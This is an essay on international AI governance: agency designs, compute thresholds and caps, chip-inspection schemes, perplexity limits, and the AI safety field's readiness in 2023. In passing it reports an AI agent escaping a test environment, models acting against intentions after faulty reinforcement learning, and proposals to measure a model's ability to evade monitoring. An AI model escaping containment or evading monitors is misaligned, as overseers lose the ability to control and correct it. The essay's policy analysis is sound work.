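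The next day Marcus and the researcher Anka Reuel called in The Economist for an international AI agency. On 22 May, six days after his Senate testimony, Altman and two colleagues published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where they wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". In the passage quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, they wanted the agency to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their models. It would cover any project above a certain level of ability or computing power. They gave no figure for either threshold and did not say what would happen to a country that refused an inspection.

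The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of an international AI agency on 12 June, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). He planned to set up an advisory body first. Global News reported, however, that "only member states can create" the agency.

In July 2023, Lewis Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities published fuller designs for four possible institutions. One would build scientific consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to advanced AI, and the fourth would be a joint safety research project. The researchers described what each could achieve and what might go wrong, but they did not draft any charters.

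In August, Robert Trager and colleagues went further with one design. Their organisation would certify governments and leave it to those governments to regulate companies. Inspectors would check whether a country's rules met the international standard and whether its regulators enforced them, much as a UN agency already does for aviation safety. Members could refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, or to sell those countries advanced chips. The design answered several of the founders' questions, including who responds to a breach, without relying on the Security Council. But it covered only civilian AI, and the standards did not exist yet. It was the closest anyone had come to "specified", and is the strongest candidate for an exception to Muehlhauser's judgement. Its feasibility depended on whether large economies were willing to threaten each other's trade.

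Governments chose lighter measures, none of which gave international inspectors the right to enter data centres. In October the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and Guterres appointed his advisory body. The participants at Bletchley commissioned a scientific report, and several countries set up national safety institutes, which later formed a network. In its final report of September 2024, the advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and left open the option of a stronger agency if the risks grew.

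### Missing designs or unwilling states

More than three years after researchers supplied designs for an agency, governments have not moved towards one, which suggests that a lack of designs was not the main obstacle. The history of nuclear control also suggests that a good design would not have been enough.

Officials today have no plan for an international AI agency as complete as the one drawn up for atomic energy in the 1940s. In July 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to seek international control of atomic energy, but gave no details of how it would work. Twenty months later, a group led by Robert Oppenheimer had finished a detailed plan. Under this plan, a UN authority would own the world's uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research on bombs. It would spread its facilities among several countries so that no country would gain too much of an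 advantage if the system collapsed.

Baruch changed this plan before presenting it in June 1946. His version would have started with a survey of Soviet resources and let the United States keep its bombs until much later. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order and required the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months. Zaidi and Dafoe think that even clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials believed they could stay ahead for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on LessWrong, describes the IAEA that eventually followed as much weaker than the agency Baruch proposed.

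This is a single case, and the two countries were entering the Cold War, but it is still a reason not to rely on detail alone. Some of the plan's detail was also wrong. Oppenheimer's group proposed that the international authority distribute "denatured" nuclear fuel, which scientists at the time mistakenly believed could not be used in a weapon. A treaty for AI could depend on an equally mistaken belief about what inspectors can detect.

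Governments have resisted much milder proposals for AI. In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI that would have had no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, as Cihon and colleagues note, and it survived only in altered form as the Global Partnership on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

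The evidence from 2023 is more mixed. Biden's administration and the Chinese government were willing to agree to something, since both signed the Bletchley declaration. They also accepted the scientific report, which needed little design work because Coons and others could point to the climate panel as a model. But the report required almost no concessions from either government. Neither country offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories, and no draft treaty was likely to change that within a few months.

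The lack of an inspectorate is therefore due more to governments' unwillingness than to a lack of designs. But the two are connected, because a government has little reason to open its data centres if nobody can show that inspections would catch a rival who cheats, and in 2023 nobody could. Research on how to verify an agreement would have helped more than another proposal for the agency's structure, and it could have started years before any minister was interested.

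### Bridgetown, Paris and Manchester

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members summarise research on non-military AI and cannot inspect anyone. The United States voted against their appointment in February 2026. At the dialogue, governments can discuss the panel's findings but cannot make binding rules. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres wants countries to use both to agree on minimum requirements for frontier systems and on common ways to evaluate and verify risks.

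Guterres made a more ambitious request on 23 November 2026, when he asked countries at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) adds that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

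Many governments at the summit also prioritized money and shared pools of computing power for poorer countries, as well as human control of frontier models. These demands could lead to an AI version of the nuclear bargain, in which countries accept oversight in return for access, but nobody in Bridgetown seems to have offered those terms.

A year is very short for a binding agreement. In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed the agency that became the IAEA, and it came into being 43 months later. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. A non-binding framework by late 2027 is more realistic. Guterres's term as UN Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be in office to push for it.

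France took a faster route with a small group of volunteers. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Paris Call has neither strict rules nor wide membership, which Cihon and colleagues had described as competing goals.

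Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
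- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to inspection, but the announcement leaves open who would choose the experts, whether they could see a model's weights, and what would happen if a company refused them. As a compact between governments, it is still "named". Britain's AI Security Institute has been testing frontier models for three years, an advantage no government had in 2023. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and it is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami. If those details include a testing procedure that other countries' institutes can repeat, G20 officials will have a specific proposal to amend.

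Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Trump and Xi have agreed to hold talks with each other about AI, which is somewhat encouraging. But in September Trump gathered leading AI executives to sign an agreement of his own, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation.

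## Limiting the computing power used for training

Training compute is probably easier for outsiders to check than anything else governments might agree to restrict, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips. Developers also need the chips before the model exists, so an official could in principle intervene before there is anything dangerous to steal.

When ChatGPT came out, researchers already knew how to measure training compute, but few had worked out how a government might control it.

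- Measurement was the most advanced part. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every three to four months. In early 2022 a group of researchers, several of whom went on to found the research group Epoch AI, published estimates for more than 100 models.
- There was a little work on monitoring chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, credits Tim Hwang with early work on how computing power might shape AI's effects on society. Shavit's own inspection scheme came out in March 2023 and was one of the first that an engineer could criticise in detail.
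- Compute thresholds, above which a legal duty begins, were new. American officials had set limits on the speed of exported chips in October 2022, but limits on the size of a training run entered draft bills and laws only in 2023.
- Compute caps, which nobody may exceed, also seem to have had no detailed proposal before 2023. That February, OpenAI suggested that leading developers might one day agree to limit how fast their training compute grew. The signatories of the pause letter asked in March for a temporary halt above GPT-4's level. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, called in TIME for a worldwide ceiling that would come down as algorithms improved.

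None of these early calls for a cap included a number. The pause letter's signatories could not easily have supplied one, because OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training compute secret. Outsiders have since estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very long text. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make the prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, and his colleagues published the resulting rule of thumb in 2020:

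*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Shavit gives almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10^23.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward training compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 671 billion into the formula would give a figure 18 times too high, so a drafter has to specify which parameters to count.

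How long a training run takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 operations per second at best, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data. The table therefore assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Point of reference | Time on 10,000 chips | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
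| 3.15 × 10^23 | GPT-3 | 22 hours | $0.4 million |
| 10^24 | Global cap proposed in October 2023 | 3 days | $1.4 million |
| 10^25 | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 29 days | $14 million |
| 10^26 | Threshold in Biden's executive order | 9.5 months | $139 million |

These costs leave out staff, failed runs and experiments. The last figure is consistent with an estimate by Senator Wiener's office that training a model above SB 1047's threshold would cost more than $100 million.

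### Catching a secret training run

A company that reports its own training compute can lie about how much it used. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, designed a scheme to catch anyone who secretly breaks a rule about large training runs, including a government with skilled hackers.

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, the software built into each chip saves a copy of the part of the model that is in the chip's memory. It also records a short fingerprint of that copy, which the owner cannot alter.
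2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings, and has to show that this run would have produced the saved copies.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers and fingerprints, and look for signs of tampering. An owner who does not want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
4. Governments and manufacturers track every chip from the factory, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

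Inspectors need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit considers a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finishing a secret run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days would take about 1,270 of them, or one in every 7,900. Each of those chips has a 95% chance of holding a saved copy from that month, so the chance *q* that a randomly chosen chip exposes the run is about 0.00012. Inspectors who check *s* chips miss the run with a probability of (1 − *q*)^*s*. To reduce this to 10%, they must check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, the job takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

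A lower limit requires more inspectors, about 2,300 for 10^24 FLOP by the same calculation. The method also reliably catches only runs that reach about double the limit, because any copy a chip saved before the run crossed the limit is evidence of a legal run.

Shavit presented the scheme as unfinished and listed the problems still to be solved. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them. The software cannot reliably distinguish training from other large computations such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Checking a developer's records by repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original run. On the four-level scale, the scheme was "specified" in March 2023, and its hardest parts depended on research that nobody had done.

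The simplest part, knowing where the chips are, is still a problem. According to Hashim and colleagues, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 that he had not known a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia's chips to China. If the manufacturer cannot track its own chips under existing export controls, inspectors cannot yet rely on its records to draw a fair sample.

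### Thresholds in Washington and Brussels

Biden's order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data such as DNA sequences. The White House did not publicly explain how it derived either threshold. The 10^26 threshold was about five times GPT-4's estimated compute, so it probably covered no existing model but would soon cover new ones. The Secretary of Commerce could later replace it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but Trump revoked the order before the department finalized the rule.

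The EU's negotiators chose a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Officials presume that a general-purpose model above the threshold poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption. The Commission can apply these duties to a model below the threshold, or change the threshold without a new law.

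Both governments set their thresholds just above or just below the computing power used to train the leading models, without having worked out at what point a model becomes dangerous. That is defensible for a reporting duty, because a threshold that is somewhat too low only creates some paperwork for a company. But DeepSeek soon showed that a threshold can also be too high and miss models it should cover. Training V3 took only a third of the computing power set as the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek used V3 as the base for the model that came close to the best American ones in January 2025.

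Thresholds on training compute were usable by the end of 2023, less than a year after the first calls for them, because methods for measuring compute were already mature, companies already recorded the relevant figures, and officials could apply a threshold without judging what a model could do.

### A cap at 10^24

In the same month as Biden's order, Miotti and Wasil (2023) proposed a cap on training compute in *Taking control*, a paper written for the Bletchley summit. Both worked for Control AI, a campaign group. They recommended that countries forbid any training run above 10^24 FLOP, except at a new multinational laboratory. They also proposed a lower "danger threshold", above which a developer would have to convince regulators that its model was safe, but they gave no figure for it.

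They described 10^24 FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT. A cap at that level would have been far more drastic than either government's threshold. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had used 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP by Shavit's figures, and GPT-4 had used about 20 times the cap. Governments would have had to forbid companies from training models like those they were already selling.

Miotti and Wasil gave weak reasons for setting the cap at 10^24 operations. They cited a 1998 forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s, GPT-4's high scores in exams for lawyers and students, and predictions that human-level AI might be only a few years away. They also noted that most AI development needs far less compute. These are reasons to have a cap soon, but not to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Moravec estimated that the brain runs at about 10^14 operations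 per second, but he did not estimate how much training it needs. At that speed, a brain would do about 10^23 operations in 30 years, a tenth of the proposed cap.

They had thought harder about how governments might reach an international limit. Under their plan, one leading country would impose a national cap, possibly by executive order, and create a procedure for halting training or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Officials would rehearse the procedure every few months, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after Bletchley. Most of the major AI powers would sign within a year, and countries that refused could face sanctions or lose access to advanced chips.

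Miotti and Wasil also wrote a draft treaty, going further than the designers of international agencies had that summer. But the IAEA had taken more than three years to set up, so a one-year schedule for a stricter agreement was never realistic. For inspections, they pointed to Shavit's scheme and to research on nuclear arms control. At 10^24, that scheme would have needed the 2,300 inspectors calculated above, and no agency had tested it. The cap was "specified", with some text, but the number and the means of enforcing it were not ready for a government to adopt.

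### Whether a cap would work

Supporters of a cap can point to the weaknesses of every other method. Testers cannot show that a strong model lacks a dangerous ability, and nobody can yet reliably identify a hidden objective from a model's internals. A regulator enforcing a cap does not have to do either, because it only checks how many operations were used to train the model. In 2023 such a rule would have affected a few large companies and almost no one else. It would also have given researchers time to improve the other methods while models were still relatively weak.

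The most serious objection to limiting training compute is that algorithms keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would need algorithms about 20 times as efficient as GPT-4's to match it, which would take just under three years at that rate. DeepSeek's V3 is roughly in line with this estimate. It outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the compute, a little over two years after OpenAI finished training GPT-4.

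A supporter could reply that a three-year delay is the point of the policy. The delay might be longer, since researchers often need large experiments to find and confirm better algorithms. This is a good reply for anyone who believes three years of safety research would make a large difference, but a supporter who makes it concedes that a fixed cap only postpones dangerous models.

Miotti and Wasil wanted their international body to revise the cap as algorithms improved. To keep models at the same level of capability for those three years, it would have had to cut the cap twentyfold, to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and 48 H100s could perform that much computation in a month. In Shavit's hypothetical scenario, catching runs of that size would take more than 45,000 inspectors. Many universities and small companies would also need permission for ordinary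 research. The body would therefore have to choose between a cap that had lost much of its effect and one that was much less enforceable, and the choice would get harder every year.

Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. A rule can count the compute used for further training, and the EU's legislators meant theirs to include fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. It is harder to count the compute people use when they run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of GPT-3 could write a million tokens of reasoning about one problem with 3.5 × 10^17 operations, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Someone could do this for thousands of problems without coming near any cap on training compute.

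A cap would also have needed other countries to take part. If only the United States had adopted it in 2023, Chinese laboratories could have overtaken American ones within a few years, and American companies would have moved some of their training abroad. Supporters would answer that the chips came from a few allied countries, which could refuse to supply anyone outside the agreement. This argument became less persuasive after DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had adapted to the export rules.

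Governments had good reasons to prefer thresholds to a cap in 2023. Researchers had not by then done most of the work that would have made a cap more credible, especially on inspections and on how quickly algorithms improve. They could have started earlier, because the basic measurements of training compute were available by 2020.

### Limiting capability in late 2026

Researchers have since tried to address some of these objections in draft treaties. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft agreement with the same cap of 10^24 FLOP. They added a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for training that follows the main run, and monitoring for any training above 10^22. Governments would also have to monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 16 of these chips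 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so it would be hard to break the cap with a cluster too small to be monitored, but inspectors would have to watch a great many small clusters. No government has adopted such a cap.

According to Hashim and colleagues, one clause of the SAFE AI Act, drafted in Congress, would let CAISI make companies limit either how fast their models improve or the resources they put into building them. Training compute is one of those resources, so CAISI could cap it without Congress having to agree on a number. Hashim and colleagues think the clause, together with a requirement for human oversight, would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues had proposed a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, but they did not say how to measure it.

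In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits that use perplexity as a shared metric, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and better models have lower scores. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss.

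A limit on perplexity would solve the main problem with a compute cap, which is that someone has to keep lowering it as algorithms improve. When a developer finds a better algorithm for pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on large amounts of text), the model reaches the perplexity limit with less compute, and the limit can stay the same. This could soon matter more. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

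Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. Because the proposal includes a measure but not these details, it is only partly "specified".

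OpenAI had a commercial reason to want common rules, since a company that slows down alone can lose customers to competitors that don't. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position.

Four days later, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes these drawbacks and includes his figures.

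The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage where developers reward it for solving problems and behaving well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

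Developers could also make their scores look worse on purpose. For example, a company could alter a model to always reserve 10% of its probability for a nonsense word. This would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 8.9 without making the model less useful. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but there are subtler ones.

Kaplan's third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks that models practise on, and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. This objection deserves the most weight, because a limit could do harm even if everyone obeyed it, by pushing developers towards riskier training.

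| What the limit applies to | Better pretraining algorithms | Gains from reinforcement learning | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Missed | Missed, unless the extra compute pushes the total over the limit | Chip records and inspections |
| Perplexity | Counted | Missed | The model before reinforcement learning, and a shared set of unseen text |
| Tests of the finished model | Counted | Counted | The finished model, and skill at bringing out its full ability |

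Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: the overall ability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure than loss, and the first two again raise the problem of elicitation.

Supporters of a slowdown viewed OpenAI's proposal more favourably. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examined a simple version in which companies would train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to overtake the best human AI researchers soon. They share much of Kaplan's concern about reinforcement learning, and think a developer may be able to build such AI from today's pretrained models.

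They also worry about an "overhang". Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms that their companies could not yet use. If a company then broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, capabilities could jump quickly. In the meantime, a thief could steal the unused discoveries. A compute cap has the same weakness, because companies could keep buying chips and improving their methods while they waited.

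Larsen and colleagues answer that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress after the limit ends outweighs the time the limit gained. Governments could also lift the limit gradually, so that companies never catch up all at once. The argument is sound if someone controls how the limit ends, but a voluntary agreement between competitors gives nobody that power. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the proposal as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki did not name one. CAISI could do this if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act.

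## Why the gaps existed and whether they could have been closed earlier

People in the AI safety field already knew about nearly all of the gaps that mattered in 2023. In 2019, Cihon had urged safety researchers to join standards committees, and in 2021 Muehlhauser had reported that his colleagues could not agree on what to ask of governments. People who were there have since offered half a dozen explanations for why so little followed. They also disagree about whether the field was unprepared at all.

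### What participants said

Many of the explanations come from *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?*, a LessWrong thread started by a reader, Ras1513, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Ras1513 asked why nobody had spent the previous decade training spokespeople, building policy contacts and preparing answers to predictable objections.

Several people replied that the field had had too few people. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* put the number of full-time technical safety researchers at about 300, which agrees with Hilton's count. A former member of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, said that in about 2019 staff there expected a public quarrel between researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who worried about future catastrophes. They had ideas for preventing it, such as having the two groups attend each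 other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved an organisation, and each got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's working week.

Others pointed to an old belief that AI would advance too suddenly for policy to matter. In the early 2000s, many people in the field imagined a clever programmer in a basement building a system that would then rapidly improve itself. Ras1513 conceded that lobbying Congress makes little sense if that programmer is the main danger.

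The expectation of a sudden jump in AI's abilities explains the early years better than the later ones. Paul Christiano had argued in 2018 that the rise would be gradual. In the 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI during this period, considers Christiano vindicated. Governments are likely to notice a gradual rise as it happens, so anyone Christiano had persuaded had reason to expect calls from officials. One person in the thread doubted that, by 2023, most of the field still expected a sudden jump, or that this expectation was the central cause of the gaps.

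People also held back because they were unsure which policies would help and feared promoting a harmful one. Experienced people had some reason to discourage beginners from drafting bills, since a bad bill can become law, while a bad research paper is usually ignored. Critics inside the field later thought this caution had gone too far. One put 90% of the blame on funders, who were reluctant to pay people they did not know well to approach policymakers. The critic added that funders gave the lack of concrete proposals as a reason not to pay for contact with policymakers, even though people needed that contact to write good proposals.

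Habits of academic writing made this worse. Researchers can recommend a licence in a paper and then list five considerations that might reverse the recommendation, but a drafter has to write what will happen. Many researchers were also bored by drafting questions such as which department should receive a form.

The last explanation is that people expected political interest to grow slowly. In a reply that appears to be his, Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had long believed AI safety would become mainstream at some point, and had chosen to advise decision-makers privately. The speed of the change surprised him. With more foresight, he would have wanted the field to have more "huge asks" ready, but he had assumed that its requests could become more ambitious gradually, as more people were convinced. Ngo gave a similar diagnosis in a 2023 talk in Berlin, blaming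 the lack of concrete policies on people expecting sudden AI progress and politics as usual.

### Verdicts on the field's record

The harshest critic in the thread, who had organised volunteers to build a website answering questions about AI safety, thought the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep". In this person's view, it had many thinkers but few people who got things done, and the thinkers sometimes discouraged anyone who tried to reach a wide audience.

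This criticism is persuasive because the change was partly foreseeable. In another reply, someone who appears to be Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that he saw it coming in 2022. He expected language models to become good enough that Google would see them as a threat to its search business, and well-connected people at a party had begun to sound anxious about AI. He cut back his technical work and started writing for a wider audience, and he held one finished paper until GPT-4 came out so that more people would read it.

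But the projects he listed were papers, a textbook and a competition for short arguments about AI risk. Even someone who predicted the rush of interest spent his time explaining the danger, and his list did not include a bill. The competition also upset some LessWrong readers, who thought it too political, and one of the people behind it said nearly all the entries were poor.

Another participant rejected the question's premise. Extinction risk had become a respectable concern, the Center for AI Safety had obtained signatures from famous people, newspapers were often sympathetic, and Britain was spending millions on safety research. All this came just after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent donor to AI safety. The participant credited 20 years of groundwork and thought the outcome would look like total failure only to people who believe nothing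 short of strict international treaties can prevent disaster.

Someone who had spent about 18 months in Washington added that the field had more people there than LessWrong readers realised. This person knew 10 to 20 AI policy people fairly well and had met perhaps 100 others. Most had started before 2022 and had ordinary jobs in think tanks or government. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5% to 10%, while figures above 30% were common on LessWrong. They therefore gave more weight to measures that would be useful even without a catastrophe. Restricting China's access to chips was their clearest success.

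It is hard to say how much credit the field deserves. China regulated deepfakes and chatbots with little influence from people worried about extinction, and the European Commission drafted the AI Act before most politicians had heard that AI might cause it. Governments would have done something about AI anyway. But Biden's executive order mentioned models that evade human control, which is hard to explain without crediting people who had worried about this for years.

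Even if the field succeeded in alarming officials, it could still have been unprepared, with little to offer them. Many of its people in Washington were trying to gain influence first and steer AI policy later. One reportedly gave up a promising path in government to do research, because the field had hardly anything for an influential person to ask for.

Jason Green-Lowe, whose Center for AI Policy wrote the 2024 licensing bill, thinks the field had plenty of ideas but too few people to promote them. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, which summarizes his series of posts, he estimates that there are three researchers for every advocate in AI governance. He counted fewer than 60 full-time advocates in the United States. He thinks researchers understand AI companies' bad incentives well enough, and that changing them takes political effort.

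*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* repeats the argument with newer figures. It estimates that American AI safety has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. In 2023, industry had seven times as many meetings about AI with the European Commission as civil society did. Only one of the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue mentioned "takeover".

Nobody knows the right ratio, so three to one isn't necessarily a mistake, and the figure depends on whether an analyst who briefs congressional staff twice a month counts as an advocate. Green-Lowe also had a stake in the question, because his center had lost its funding and the series began partly as an appeal for donations. Still, his own bill had no sponsor, which is consistent with the imbalance.

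Green-Lowe's own examples suggest that the ideas were less finished than he implies. He lists eleven "orphaned" policies that nobody is promoting, and most of them lack text or a crucial number. His center wanted AI developers to carry insurance but never settled how much, what the policy should cover or how large the deductible could be. An advocate who took that idea to Congress would have had to answer those questions at the first meeting. The list also includes a proposed ban on autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams, a figure he suspects comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls.

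The remaining view is that detailed plans would have been wasted. One participant in the thread argued that it was unclear in advance what to ask for or which objections to answer, so a plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. Voters cared far more about the economy and health care, and there was no sign that this would soon change. The estimate that China was two or three years behind shows how quickly a talking point can become outdated.

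Leicht goes further and argues that acting early did damage. A rule against a future danger imposes paperwork now and brings its benefits later, if at all, which makes it easy to attack. Some policymakers left meetings about AI and biological weapons feeling more urgency than the evidence justified, and advocates lost credibility when studies found limited risk from the models of the time. The fight over SB 1047 also brought together opponents who will find it easier to organise next time.

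### Three disagreements behind the verdicts

People disagree about whether draft proposals were what the field lacked most. Ngo thought so in 2023. He argued that AI progress had created a great deal of political will without the field having to work for it, and that the best the field could offer in response was a deeply flawed proposal for a six-month pause. Others replied that an idea such as licensing was concrete enough to start building support, since agencies commonly work out the details after politicians decide to act. They thought the field also lacked relationships with officials.

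The record suggests that the usefulness of ready policy text depended on who was acting. Biden and Sunak could act without a new law, and both used what was available within months. Drafters elsewhere then copied the compute threshold in Biden's order. For this kind of executive action, a finished paragraph with a defensible number was very useful. Congress has passed none of its bills on frontier models, so a lack of votes was a bigger obstacle there than a lack of text.

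The executive order was the quicker route, but the next president could revoke it. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe argues that safety advocates should have insisted on sponsors from both parties instead of pushing an executive order backed by only one. He found in 2025 that Republican staff were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting for the administration's position. His advice makes sense for a bill, but advocates who held out for a bill in 2023 would probably have got nothing that year, and the threshold outlasted the order.

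People also disagree about whether anyone could have written useful detail by 2021. The best evidence that they could not is the EU's AI Act, whose 2021 draft did not provide for systems like ChatGPT. But the draft also shows that an outdated text can be useful, because EU legislators could amend it in 2023 instead of starting over.

How quickly a draft becomes outdated also depends on its subject. A list of dangerous abilities written in 2021 would have needed heavy revision. Rules on incident reports, whistleblowers or auditors' access depend much less on what the latest model can do, and American law already had precedents for them in other industries. GPT-3, which convinced some sceptics in the thread that progress was faster than they had thought, came out about two and a half years before ChatGPT. That was enough time to write and revise a bill, but barely enough to develop a European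 standard.

Preparing a licensing bill in advance would have cost roughly $1.4 million, assuming that five people spent 2020 writing it, one person kept it up to date through 2021 and 2022, and each cost $200,000 a year. That is less than a month of CSET's later funding. If there was a one in five chance that anyone would need the bill while it was current, the expected cost per useful bill would have been $7 million. The staffing, cost and probability figures are assumptions, but they would have to be wrong by a large factor to make the bill unaffordable for the field's main funder.

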